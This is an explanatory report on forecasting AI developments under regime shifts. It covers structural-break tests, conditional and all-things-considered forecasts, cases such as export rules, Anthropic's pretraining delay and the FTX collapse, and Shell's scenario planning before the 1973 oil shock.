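# Handling regime shifts that cannot be modelled in AI strategy and forecasting

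## What a regime shift is and three ways to treat one

A regime shift is a change in the process that produces events, after which the relationships a forecast relied on no longer hold. Companies, governments and charities that plan around artificial intelligence (AI) rely on forecasts of how capable the systems will be in two years, what computing power will cost and what the law will allow. Most of these forecasts extend patterns from recent years. Occasionally a regime shift breaks those patterns, such as when a government restricts a product at a few days' notice or a company that others depend on goes bankrupt.

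Planners usually have no model of regime shifts. They can leave these shifts out of the main forecast (the single projection or distribution an organisation uses for planning by default), handle them separately with their own plan, or assign them a probability and include it in that forecast.

### Structural breaks

Many surprises are not regime shifts, and economists have an exact way to draw the line. Suppose a planner follows quarterly spending on data centres in some country, in billions of dollars, and describes it by a straight line:

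y(t) = a + b·t + e(t)

Here t counts quarters, a is the starting level, b is the rise per quarter and e(t) is random noise. In this example, b is 2 and the noise has a standard deviation of 1, so about two-thirds of the quarterly values fall within 1 of the line.

One quarter may land 3 above the line, a rare draw that happens about once in 740 quarters if the noise follows the bell curve. The model still works, and the next quarter will probably fall back near the line. Or the planner may have an unknown parameter, having put b at 2 when it was 2.5 all along. The error then grows to 4 after eight quarters, but the old data remain good evidence, and each new quarter improves the estimate.

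A structural break is a change in a or b. Suppose b is 2 for twenty quarters and 6 from then on. Four quarters after the change, a forecast that still uses 2 is 16 too low. Including the old data now makes the estimate of b too low, because a single line fitted to all 24 quarters has a slope of about 2.4, while spending is now growing at 6 per quarter.

The economist Gregory Chow published the standard test for a break in 1960. The analyst fits one line to all the data, then one line to the data before the suspected date and another to the data after it, and compares the squared errors:

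F = [(S − S₁ − S₂) / k] ÷ [(S₁ + S₂) / (n − 2k)]

S is the sum of squared errors around the single line, S₁ and S₂ are the sums around the separate lines, k is the number of parameters in each line (two), and n is the number of observations. In the example, F is about 130. If one line had held throughout, a value above 5.8 would occur in fewer than one in a hundred samples. However, the test needs several observations from after the break, so a planner can use it to detect a shift that has already happened but not to foresee one.

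Whether an event is a regime shift also depends on whose model you are using. A venture fund with two hundred start-ups expects many of them to fail, so its model already allows for one of them going bankrupt. The same bankruptcy is a regime shift for a business that built its product on that start-up's software.

### What "cannot model" means

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), the American economist Frank Knight distinguished risk from uncertainty. Under risk, a person can calculate the odds, as with dice, or estimate them by counting many similar cases. Knight's example was a champagne maker who loses a steady share of bottles to bursting and can therefore treat the loss as an ordinary cost. Under uncertainty, there is no group of similar cases to count, so the person must rely on judgement. Scholars still dispute whether a probability can express that judgement.

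Regime shifts and Knight's uncertainty overlap but are not the same. The European Union's AI Act, passed in 2024, set 2 August 2025 as the start date for duties on makers of general-purpose models. That changed the rules for a whole industry, but anyone could know the date in advance. The hard cases are shifts that also involve Knight's uncertainty, and planners can be ignorant about these to different degrees.

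With an *unknown rate*, the planner can name the kind of event and roughly describe its effects, but has too few past cases to say how often it happens. New export rules and most bankruptcies are examples. With an *unknown size*, the planner can name the event but can't say how far it would go or by what route. A jump in AI capability is the usual example. An *unlisted* shift is one that nobody involved has thought of, so planners can identify it only in hindsight. Forecasters who want to allow for such shifts reserve some probability for a catch-all, which covers every possibility nobody has listed.

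### Cases from 2022 to 2026

**Sudden regulation.** On 9 April 2025 the US government told the chip maker Nvidia that it would need a licence to export its H20 chip to China. Nvidia disclosed the order to investors six days later and warned of up to $5.5 billion in charges for stock and purchase commitments. The eventual charge was $4.5 billion. By July the company had announced that the government had promised to grant licences, so the shift had partly reversed within about three months.

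In April 2024, a planner had enough evidence to list a third round of US chip restrictions as a possibility, but little basis for estimating how often such rules would come. Washington had restricted Nvidia's best chips in October 2022. Nvidia then designed slower chips to fit under the limits, and a second rule restricted those in October 2023. Nvidia designed the H20 to comply with the new limits. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, had said in 2023 that updates would probably come at least once a year. The planner could not have known the month of the next rule, its technical threshold or who would be president by then.

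AI mathematics in 2026 is an example of a capability jump. In May, OpenAI published a counterexample to the unit distance conjecture, a geometry problem open since 1946. Within about a week, human mathematicians adapted the core technique to disprove another major conjecture, The Decoder reported. By August, many mathematicians were describing such developments as a phase transition, according to Quanta Magazine (2026). On 6 October, OpenAI released results on 372 of the roughly 4,000 open problems it had given to an unreleased model. The model fully solved 63% of the 372 and solved special cases of another 27%. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the average computing cost of a result very roughly between $100 and $1,000. It also notes that only 21% of the results were counterexamples, so the model was mostly proving or disproving general statements by argument.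 In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Tim Santens wrote that one theorem had seemed "complete science fiction". On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis with the company's Claude models.

djbinder (2026) wrote in *Quantifying the mathocalypse* that AI systems, and people leaning heavily on them, had solved dozens of open problems within a few months, and saw no precedent for this in the history of science. A calculation with invented numbers shows how to tell a rare result of the old process from a regime shift. Suppose mathematicians had always solved an average of four problems a year from a list of famous ones, with each solution independent of the others, and then 32 were solved in half a year. Under the old process, the chance of 32 or more in that time would be about 2 in 10²⁷. Independence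 is too strong an assumption, since breakthroughs do cluster when one technique opens several problems, but clustering on this scale would itself be a new process.

In July 2025, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which put them level with the best secondary-school students. Solving open problems was plainly a possible next step, and the research group Epoch AI assembled a pilot set of 14 unsolved ones, the *FrontierMath* open problems, to test whether any system could solve them. Experts disagreed about whether this was close. The mathematician Daniel Litt told Epoch AI before the jump that models had "not really succeeded" where a problem called for creativity. He saw long tasks as the main obstacle, because no model could do work that takes a person six months. A planner in late 2025 could therefore have foreseen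 that AI might solve open problems, but not the size of the jump or its mechanism, which places this shift in the unknown-size grade.

The quantity the planner was following also matters. Problems resolved per year jumped, but the systems' underlying ability may have climbed smoothly past the level at which they start to solve research problems. *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (Makrehchi, 2025) proposed a "forecastability test" for regime shifts in AI. Under this test, AI is still in its normal regime as long as simple scaling models (formulas that predict a system's performance from the computing power and data behind it) keep working, and abrupt failures of these models across many fields would be evidence of a shift. A forecaster could have seen the scaling formulas hold all through 2026 while every forecast about the working life of mathematicians went wrong.

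**Collapse.** Character.AI ran a popular service on which people talk with AI characters. Investors valued it at $1 billion in 2023 (Koebler, *Character.ai's Bankruptcy Documents Show the Economics of AI Don't Work*, 2026). It filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and blamed "significant legal, regulatory, and operational headwinds" (*An Update on Character.ai*, 2026). It owed more than $50 million (Law360, *Character.AI Files Ch. 11 With $20M Sale Bid From Disney*). Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a licence to Character.AI's intellectual property (CBS News, *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*, 2026), and the company said it would wind the platform down if nobody made a bid that could keep it running.

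Much of the trouble was public a year earlier. On 29 October 2025 the company said that it would stop under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) reported that the decision followed many lawsuits and growing pressure from lawmakers. In January 2026 the Kentucky Attorney General (2026) filed a complaint against the company and its founders. A customer who watched only the lawsuits would have missed the financial problems, which were harder to see from outside. Koebler reported that the company conceded in the court papers that its business would have been unsustainable even without the legal costs.

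The failure of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX in November 2022 affected AI planning more directly, because its founders had set up one of the largest funders of work on AI safety. The FTX Future Fund opened in February 2022 and had committed over $160 million to AI safety and other causes by September. Its staff resigned on 10 November, and FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day. The fund's arrival and its disappearance nine months later were both regime shifts for the field.

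Someone who asked in 2021 how safe a crypto exchange was could have started from a 2013 study by Tyler Moore and Nicolas Christin, which found that 18 of 40 Bitcoin exchanges had already closed. But FTX was far bigger than those, and investors had just valued it at $25 billion, so a planner could reasonably have doubted that the earlier exchanges were the right reference class (a set of past cases similar enough to supply a starting frequency). FTX's misuse of customers' money was not public. A funder that stops paying is an unknown-rate event. FTX's bankruptcy also exposed grantees to an event that was probably unlisted for most of them: the estate could ask for past grants back. Effective Ventures, a group of charities, agreed in 2023 to return about $27 million.

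### The three treatments

Suppose a charity wants to know when AI systems will be able to do most of its researchers' work. Its forecaster has studied the trend and made the forecast in the middle column below, which holds only if nobody deliberately slows AI development. The numbers are invented.

| Year of arrival | If there is no slowdown | With a 20% chance of a slowdown |
|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 20% | 16% |
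| 2029 | 25% | 20% |
| 2030 | 15% | 12% |
| 2031 | 10% | 8% |
| 2032 or later | 30% | 44% |

A planner who *leaves the shift out* plans by the middle column. Its entries are conditional probabilities. The probability of A given B, written P(A | B), is the share of the cases with B in which A also happens, or P(A and B) ÷ P(B). The whole column is a conditional forecast, a forecast of what happens if a stated assumption holds. The planner doesn't need an opinion on how likely a slowdown is, but does need to write the assumption down where readers will see it, notice when it fails, and then make a new forecast.

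On a *separate track*, the charity still plans by the middle column but also prepares for a slowdown. Someone writes a scenario, which is a coherent account of one possible future, used to test plans rather than to predict. They also draft a response, choose signs that would show a slowdown was coming, such as a bill leaving committee, and watch for them. Military planners disagree about how probable a war over Taiwan is but prepare responses anyway. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report for the research organisation RAND, recommends the same approach for AI that can do most economically valuable work. It also calls for explicit points of reassessment, for example when AI systems can finish multiweek software projects on their own. A separate track takes staff time for as long as it stays open, so the planner has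 to choose which shifts deserve one. That choice requires a rough view of which shifts are plausible and which would hurt most.

The planner who *gives the shift a number* moves to the right-hand column, an all-things-considered forecast: a forecast of what will in fact happen, adjusted by judgement for everything the model leaves out. The arithmetic weights each possible world by its probability:

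P(A) = P(A | shift) · P(shift) + P(A | no shift) · P(no shift)

If a slowdown would push arrival to 2032 or later, the chance of arrival by the end of 2030 falls from 60% to 0 × 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 48%. This treatment therefore requires two judgements that the trend cannot supply, the probability of the shift and a forecast for the world after it. A planner deciding whether an action is worth taking needs more than these. Sarma and colleagues point out that knowing an event has a 20% chance is little help in judging whether a given action would change that chance, so they want forecasters to answer conditional questions, one for each course of action a government might take.

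How much the number changes depends on which summary the charity plans by. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2029 in both columns. The median, the year that splits the probability in half, moves from 2030 to 2031. At a 40% chance of a slowdown, the median would fall in 2032 or later, but the mode would still be 2029. Published AI forecasts often give only one of the two. For instance, the large expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite has a median of 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task. Readers can't tell from that figure alone which year the respondents found most likely, or how much weight they gave to a deliberate slowdown.

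A planner can treat shifts in different ways within one plan, but how much the planner knows about each one limits the options. The planner could put an export rule with two precedents on a separate track or give it a rough probability. For a jump in capability, the planner is more likely to lack a forecast of the world after the shift than any other part of the analysis. A shift the planner has not listed cannot have its own scenario or warning signs, so the planner either reserves a catch-all for such shifts or, by default, leaves them out.

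## Leaving shifts out of the main forecast

If a planner deliberately leaves a shift out of a forecast and tells readers so, people can check the forecast against events and compare it with others. If the shift later looks likely, someone can work out its effect and add it. The drawback is that the forecast may describe an unlikely future, and readers easily remember the date it predicts but forget that it assumes the shift won't happen.

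### What a conditional forecast is good for

The charity estimated a 60% chance that AI would do most of its researchers' work by the end of 2030 if nobody slowed development, and 48% once it allowed for a slowdown. If nobody slows development and 2030 ends without such systems, that counts against the 60% and the trend behind it. If the charity had published only the 48%, which combines the trend with a guess about politics, its readers could not tell which of the two to correct.

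The AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development, has checked its own work this way. In April 2025 it published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month scenario with figures for many of the steps. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, compared the figures for 2025 with what had happened and found that measured progress was roughly 65% of the scenario's pace. By July 2026, with more data, they put it nearer 75%. If the scenario had been an average over worlds with and without a slowdown, they would have had no single path to compare with actual progress.

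Forecasters can also use a condition as an excuse. If any slowdown voids a forecast, a forecaster whose date was three years too early can blame one postponed training run. To reject that excuse, readers need an estimate of how much delay the postponement could have caused.

It is easier to find out why two models disagree when they share a condition. ronbodkin (2026), in *AI Takeoff*, adapted an AI Futures Project model to predict when AI will beat top human experts at virtually all tasks. In the adapted model, researchers try ideas in small experiments, run the best ones at scale, and then judge whether the measured gain is worth anything in real use. ronbodkin assumed that AI systems improve slowly at this last judgement, by 0.5 standard deviations for each year of progress at the 2025 pace, against 3 for the step from small experiments to large ones. The model gives February 2029 "absent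 any pacing", meaning that nobody deliberately holds development back. With 3 for both, it gives June 2027, close to the project's own median of July 2027. The gap of about 19 months between ronbodkin's forecast and the project's therefore comes almost entirely from one number, so the two sides know which assumption to argue about. If one of them had also allowed for new laws, the gap would have included a disagreement about politics as well.

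### Two official precedents

The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which gives the US Congress budget estimates, has worked this way for decades. Its baseline projects federal spending, revenue and deficits for ten years, assuming that current laws generally stay the same. The CBO describes the baseline as a benchmark for measuring the effects of proposed laws, not a prediction of future deficits.

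In 2012 the CBO's baseline had revenue rising steeply because tax cuts from the previous decade were due to expire at the end of the year. Few people in Washington expected Congress to let them all lapse, and the CBO also published an alternative scenario in which most of them continued. In January 2013 Congress kept most of the cuts, and the CBO estimated that the act would add about $4 trillion to deficits over ten years compared with the baseline. Anyone who had taken the baseline as a prediction was wrong by roughly that amount. But Congress knew what its decision cost only because the baseline had assumed the cuts would expire.

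The choice of condition can change the sign of the answer. In June 2025 the CBO estimated that the Senate's tax and spending bill would add about $3.3 trillion to deficits over ten years, measured against current law. At the Senate's request, it also measured the bill against a baseline that treated expiring tax cuts as permanent, and estimated that the bill would reduce deficits by about $0.5 trillion.

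Although the CBO bases its projections on current law, a 1985 budget act requires it to assume that Congress will renew some large programmes, including food assistance, when their authorisation runs out. When the CBO checks its old projections, it first removes the estimated effects of laws passed since then, so that it scores the forecast it made.

The Bank of England has moved towards scenarios more recently. Its central forecast for inflation assumed that interest rates would follow the path financial markets expected, which was not necessarily the path its rate-setting committee had in mind. It published the forecast as a fan chart, with shaded bands showing the uncertainty around the centre. Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve, reviewed the Bank's forecasting and recommended in April 2024 that it drop the fan charts, put less weight on the forecast tied to market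 rates, and publish selected scenarios beside the central forecast. The Bank's May 2025 report included one scenario in which weak demand brought inflation down faster and another in which pressure on wages and prices lasted longer. Scenarios show readers what would have to happen for inflation to stray from the forecast and how the Bank might respond, while a fan chart shows only how far it might stray.

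The CBO's condition that current law stays in place suits Congress, its main reader, particularly well, because Congress decides whether the law will change and would get little from an estimate of its own future votes. But a firm working out its tax bill for 2030 can't control those votes, so it needs to know which law is likely.

### The AI Futures Project in 2026

By August 2026, the AI Futures Project had been publishing forecast dates for AI milestones for more than a year. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) explained that the project's supporting material had implied that these dates allowed for non-technical slowdowns, such as government intervention. In practice, the forecasters hadn't thought much about such slowdowns, and some had explicitly assumed that the dates excluded them. They decided to make all future forecasts conditional on AI progressing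 as fast as is technically feasible, which they thought more informative than trying to account for how likely various levels of slowdown were.

The update gave each author's dates for an "Automated Coder", an AI so good that the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding.

| Author | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
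| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

Halstead's and Lifland's medians are a year apart. In the charity's table, a 20% chance of a slowdown moved the median by a year. Before August, a reader who saw a one-year gap between two of the authors could not tell whether they disagreed about AI or had answered different questions. The authors call these dates "all-things-considered" because they adjust the model's output for its likely errors, but the dates are still conditional forecasts in this report's terms because they leave slowdowns out.

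Whether this is a good reason to leave shifts out depends on the reader. Like Congress, someone deciding whether to slow AI down needs to know what will happen if they don't. The AI Futures Project used Kokotajlo and Lifland's median parameters as a baseline when it compared policies for pacing AI. A charity about to sign a five-year lease has no say in that decision and needs to know what will happen, including whether AI is slowed down.

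The exclusion would matter less if slowdowns were unlikely before the forecast dates. In the comments on the project's post about those policies, one reader estimated that a new US rule would take four to six years to become enforceable, by which time most of the authors' median dates would have passed. Another replied that Congress can pass emergency bills within days, as it did after the September 2001 attacks. Neither argument applies to a company that slows down voluntarily, as happened three and a half months after the August update.

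On 30 November Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the first and longest stage of building a model. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces the passage. The delay ran from November to January, and Anthropic wanted the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights, the numbers that make up the trained system. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay. The company would postpone the run further if needed, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Amodei's essay called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" but argued for slowing it.

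Taken literally, the condition "as fast as is technically feasible" had now failed. The project could keep its forecast because its model could estimate how much this failure affected it. In August the project had started to simulate the leading company's training run explicitly, partly to predict the effect of policies that restrict computing power. One day after Amodei's announcement, Lifland (2026) reported in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* that the delay pushed back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of 2 to 3 days. Lifland thought this slightly too low.

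The six-week hold-up caused a delay of only a few days because it affected one training run while Anthropic's other research continued. Amodei had also adopted, as an experiment, a 14-day wait before Anthropic uses each new frontier model to improve the next ones, and had proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Such a wait slows every round of AI helping to build better AI, so its modelled effects are much larger. Outsiders could model these waits too. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) used the project's latest model to estimate the effect on the arrival of superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. They attribute the limited effect to researchers continuing to work with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

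| Measure | Milestone | Modelled delay | Estimate by |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pretraining run starts six weeks late | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | about 4 weeks | Lifland |
| 14-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 37 days | Gould and Bostock |
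| 60-day wait after each new model | Superintelligence | 126 days | Gould and Bostock |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Full automation of AI research | about 2 months | Lifland |
| 60- to 90-day wait after each new model | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months | Lifland |

When Amodei called the six weeks "very substantial", he was comparing them with a company's lead over its competitors. Leading US companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so six weeks is a large part of that lead, even if it hardly changes when the technology arrives. The delay is therefore important for forecasting which company will be ahead in 2027, but nearly irrelevant to forecasting when AI will automate office work.

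This is the best evidence so far that forecasters can add an excluded event afterwards, but the case was easy because the model already included a training run and the delay had a stated length. Even then, outsiders could not be sure that anything had changed. One commenter on the passage StanislavKrym posted asked whether Anthropic had just finished pretraining some models and would have spent the following weeks on later stages of training anyway. For a new law or the collapse of a large company, a forecaster may have no part of the model to adjust.

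### Garrabrant's example

There are two ways to calculate a forecast "conditional on" something not happening, and they can give dates decades apart. Garrabrant (2018), in *Don't Condition on no Catastrophes*, shows this with an imaginary forecaster called Alice. She believes that, if nothing else intervened, artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI roughly as capable as people in every area, would arrive within the next 100 years, with every year equally likely. She believes the same of a nuclear war that would wipe humanity out. The two dates are independent, and whichever event comes first prevents the other.

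If Alice ignores war, her median date for AGI is 50 years from now.

She could instead condition on AGI coming first, and keep only the futures in which it does. When AGI is due in year 10, the war falls later in 90% of cases, so Alice keeps 90% of those futures. When AGI is due in year 90 she keeps only 10%. The futures that remain lean towards early AGI:

P(AGI by year t | AGI comes first) = 1 − (1 − t/100)²

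This reaches one half when 1 − t/100 equals √0.5 (about 0.707), so the median is 29.3 years. Garrabrant gives the median as 33 years, but that is the mean.

Alice can also leave the war in and ask how likely it is that AGI will actually have arrived:

P(AGI by year t, with no war before it) = t/100 − ½ · (t/100)²

War comes first in half of all futures, so this probability climbs to 50% only at year 100.

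| AGI by year | War ignored | Given that AGI comes first | War left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 25% | 44% | 22% |
| 50 | 50% | 75% | 37.5% |
| 75 | 75% | 94% | 47% |
| 100 | 100% | 100% | 50% |

Conditioning on AGI coming first can perversely shorten an AGI forecast in response to news about the war. If Alice learned that the war would come within 50 years, with each year equally likely, her conditional median for AGI would drop from 29.3 years to 14.6, even though she had learned nothing about AI.

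Garrabrant suspects that most people who hear the conditional question answer as if war were magically impossible, and thinks this version of the question is more useful because it makes people's models easier to compare. In the post's procedure for answering it, a forecaster draws a possible future at random. If that future ends in war in year 40, the forecaster draws again from the futures in which neither war nor AGI has happened by year 40, and repeats this until one ends with AGI. Alice's median is again 50. A commenter warned that some people leave disasters out without thinking while others carefully adjust for them, which produces a mixture of answers. Eight years later, the AI Futures Project found such a mixture among its own authors.

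Several commenters doubted that the two dates could be independent. A war might speed up AI through military spending, and it isn't obvious whether a forecaster who sets war aside should also set aside the arms race. Dependence between slowdowns and AI progress could even reverse Alice's result. Suppose a fast world, with AGI in 2028, and a slow one, with AGI in 2032, are equally likely. Governments are more likely to step in when AI is advancing quickly, so suppose the chance of a slowdown is 40% in the fast world and 10% in the slow one. Among the futures without a slowdown, the fast world's share is 0.5 × 0.6 ÷ (0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 40%. Conditioning on no slowdown makes AGI look later because the absence of a slowdown is evidence of slow progress. A forecaster who instead asks what would happen if nobody were able to slow AI keeps the fast world at 50%.

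Conditions that set a threshold cause a different problem, which another commenter illustrated with a forecast of the first human landing on another planet. Suppose you expect the landing in 50 years if all goes well, but see a 30% chance of a disaster that would delay it. If the delay would be 10 years, your average date is 53 years away, and if it would be 40 years, your average date is 62 years away. But if the disaster is slightly worse, so that it counts as a catastrophe and the condition excludes it, your forecast drops back to 50 years. A condition such as "no substantial slowdown" works the same way, so a forecaster who comes to expect governments to slow AI development more sharply can end up publishing an earlier date.

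### How exclusions add up

Each exclusion can look reasonable on its own. Suppose a planner leaves out ten shifts, such as a new export rule, a war over Taiwan or the bankruptcy of a supplier. Each has a 5% chance of happening in any year, and they are independent. One of them has only a 14% chance of happening within three years, and few people would rebuild a plan around that. For all ten together, the chance of at least one is

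1 − 0.95^(10 × 3) = 1 − 0.95³⁰ ≈ 79%

The chance that at least one of the ten shifts happens is 40% after one year and 92% after five. If a three-year forecast is conditional on none of them happening, that condition has about a one in five chance of holding.

This is less alarming partly because shifts often share causes. A war over Taiwan, for example, would also bring new export rules and bankrupt some suppliers. If all ten shifts always arrived together, the chance of any would be no more than 14%, and real cases lie between that and the figure for independent shifts. Many shifts also turn out to have little effect on the decision, as Anthropic's delay did. A planner therefore needs to count the shifts that would change a decision. If only four of the ten would, the chance of at least one of those in three years is still 46%.

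*AI 2027* shows how leaving out shifts affects a detailed story. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, agreed with much of the scenario but called it "unrealistically smooth". It was written one step at a time, each being what seemed most plausible next. Harms listed events that this method leaves out, including tariffs on AI chips, a terrorist attack, a superpower invading a neighbour, and a chief executive being exposed as a criminal. Adding a few such events would make the story more realistically weird, but any particular set of them would make it less likely to come true.

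In the example of ten invented shifts, the probability that none happens within three years is 21%. The probability that one particular shift happens and no others do is about 3.6%. A forecast with no shifts is therefore about six times as likely to be right as a forecast with only one named shift, but it would still be wrong about four times in five.

Surprises also tend to push the date later. Harms argued that a hardware breakthrough could speed AI up, but by less than strict regulation or the collapse of civilisation could slow it down. Large surprises therefore lengthen the late tail of the forecast without moving its peak. Harms put loss of human control at the end of 2027 in the most likely story (the mode) and around 2030 or 2031 in the median one. A team that must be ready for an early arrival can reasonably plan around the mode, but a team whose budget must last until the systems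 arrive needs to plan around the median or a later date.

### Labelling a conditional forecast

A forecast that leaves out a possible shift is safer to quote when that condition is in the same sentence as the number. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, does this by giving a possible median for superintelligence of early 2028 "without any slowdown interventions". The AI Futures Project's forecast of November 2026 is harder to quote safely because the condition is separated from the date. In the headline of *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) announce that it looks as if the intelligence explosion "will happen in 2027 after all", but "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown" comes several paragraphs later, in brackets.

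It also differs from the August condition. Anthropic's six-week delay breaks "as fast as is technically feasible" but probably doesn't count as a "substantial" slowdown. A shortage of chips would be compatible with both, since nobody would have caused it deliberately and it would limit what was feasible. The following rules would prevent most such confusion:

- Put the condition in the headline, on the chart and in every sentence that gives the date.
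- Word it so that a stranger could tell whether it has failed. "No slowdown" is too vague. "No government or company holds back frontier training by more than three months in total" is something people can check.
- Say whether you mean futures in which the shift happens not to occur, or a world in which it could not occur. For most baselines the second is the better choice, because the chance of the shift then has no influence on the date.
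- List what the forecast does allow for, such as chip shortages or errors in the model.
- If several exclusions together are more likely than not to fail, say so, even if you give no exact probability.
- Date the forecast, and say who will revise it when the condition fails. Keep the old version, so that people can still score it.

For the charity, the label might read: "Our median forecast, made in December 2026, is 2030 if no government or company deliberately holds back frontier training by more than three months in total. The forecast allows for chip shortages and model error. The research director will revise it within two weeks if the condition fails."

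Even a carefully stated condition can get dropped. After the summary, Jurkovic leaves it out of a section heading, which states that timelines to superintelligence "are very short now". The earliest sign that people have taken a conditional forecast as a plain prediction is that they repeat its date without the condition, which can be checked in slides and budget papers. Another sign is that they compare the date with one from a prediction market. Traders who bet on when AGI will arrive have to allow for laws and wars, so part of any gap between their date and a conditional one is unrelated to technology.

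An organisation's spending shows more reliably than its wording whether it is relying on the forecast's condition that no shift occurs. If it plans to use its last reserves in the forecast year, or has signed contracts that pay off only if the date holds, it has bet on that condition, whether or not anyone decided to. After a shift, people may also call the forecast wrong when only its condition failed. Harms predicted that readers would one day say this of *AI 2027* because some unlikely event had happened. The most serious sign that people have forgotten the condition is the circular argument that a slowdown must be unlikely because the main forecast doesn't show one.

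## Separate tracks in companies

Royal Dutch Shell is the best-known company to have put a regime shift on a separate track. It wrote scenarios of an oil shock before the one of October 1973. Banks use a stricter version, the stress test, in which a regulator chooses the disaster and each bank must hold enough capital to survive it.

### Shell before the 1973 oil shock

From 1965 Shell planned with a system called Unified Planning Machinery, which looked six years ahead and assumed that the business would keep growing as before. Studies that looked further ahead then suggested that oil would become scarce and its price would jump. In 1971 Shell began to experiment with scenarios, and for the first year it kept the old system running alongside them. Pierre Wack, the economist who led much of the work, describes it in *Scenarios* (1985).

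The first set contained four scenarios. One had no surprises and came almost unchanged from the old system. In another, oil-producing governments tripled their tax take; in a third, the world economy grew half as fast; and in the fourth, coal and nuclear power displaced some oil. Wack thought the set reasonably well designed, but Shell's top managers could not use it. They were used to uncertainty, since they regularly risked $5 million or $50 million on exploration that might find no oil. But for drilling they had geological theory, similar rock structures to compare and ways to spread the risk. The scenarios listed outcomes but gave the managers no basis for judging between them.

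Wack's team then looked for what he called predetermined elements, events that have already happened, or almost certainly will, but whose consequences have not yet unfolded. His example is heavy monsoon rain on the upper Ganges. Anyone who knows about the rain can predict roughly when the towns downstream will flood. Someone planning AI strategy could include data centres already under construction and laws with a fixed start date.

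The team looked for such elements in the oil market by studying what each producing government wanted. Iran's reserves would start to shrink within about five years, so it would gain more from higher prices than from higher output. Saudi Arabia could pump far more oil, but would then earn more than it could usefully spend. The team sorted the exporters by the size of their reserves and their ability to spend the income. No country had plenty of both, so none had the oil and the motive to meet the demand that forecasters expected. A shortage was therefore close to certain, although managers had been treating future supply as uncertain. The date of the shortage and the size of the price rise were still unknown.

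In September 1972 the team presented two families of scenarios. In the A family, supply ran short in 1975, when a price agreement with the producers was due for renegotiation. The B family assumed that enough oil would somehow turn up, to show managers what their existing plans depended on. One B scenario needed three "miracles". Companies had to find huge reserves in every oil province at once, producers had to sell oil for money they didn't need, and supply had to continue without interruption from war or accident, because there would be no spare capacity. Shell's exploration staff put the chance of finding enough oil at 30% for each province. With five provinces and independent finds, the chance of finding enough in all five would be 0.3⁵, or about 0.2%.

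Shell's top management responded by adopting scenario planning in the central offices and the larger operating companies. The next level of managers also seemed to like the presentations. But over the following months, Wack found that no more than a third of the company's critical decision centres were acting on them.

In 1973 the team made the shock part of the standard outlook. Business as usual survived only in two "phantom" scenarios, in which the shock came 5 or 15 years late. Those were typical times for bringing a new plant into service and for paying it off. The team used them to measure regret, the gap between what a plan yields in a given future and what the best plan for that future would have yielded. Suppose a refinery costs $150 million, takes five years to build and then earns $25 million a year until the shock makes it worthless. (The numbers are invented and ignore interest.)

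| When the shock comes | Profit if Shell builds | Regret if it builds | Regret if it cancels |
|---|---|---|---|
| At once | −$150 million | $150 million | 0 |
| 5 years late | −$150 million | $150 million | 0 |
| 15 years late | $100 million | 0 | $100 million |

A manager who doubts the date of the shock can see from this that a delay of five years would not rescue the refinery.

The team also told each part of the company what to expect. Exploration managers would soon lose most of their concessions, and refiners would soon be in a low-growth industry. Local companies would have to respond independently because the shock would affect each country differently. The oil embargo that began in October convinced the remaining doubters. According to Wack, Shell by then had the shared understanding it needed to hand more decisions to its local companies, and so it adjusted faster.

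### The dispute over probabilities

Scenario planners have argued for decades about whether to say how likely each scenario is. Millett (2009), in *Should Probabilities Be Used with Scenarios?*, sets out both sides. Herman Kahn, who developed scenarios for military planning at RAND in the 1950s, gave none of them a probability. Ian Wilson, a planner at General Electric, led a team that wrote four scenarios for the American consumer market up to 1980 and gave each an intuitive probability. Wilson's project finished before Wack's. He later moved to the consulting group at SRI International, worked closely with Shell's planners and stopped assigning probabilities.

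The Shell school worried most that assigning probabilities to scenarios would lead managers to plan for the most likely one and neglect the rest, even though an unlikely scenario might pose the greatest threat. Its members also thought that probabilities suggest a precision nobody has and distract from the story, and that forecasts capture trends but miss breaks in them. They had found that a team can usually agree that a scenario is plausible but rarely on how probable it is, so asking for a probability divides the people who must carry out the plan.

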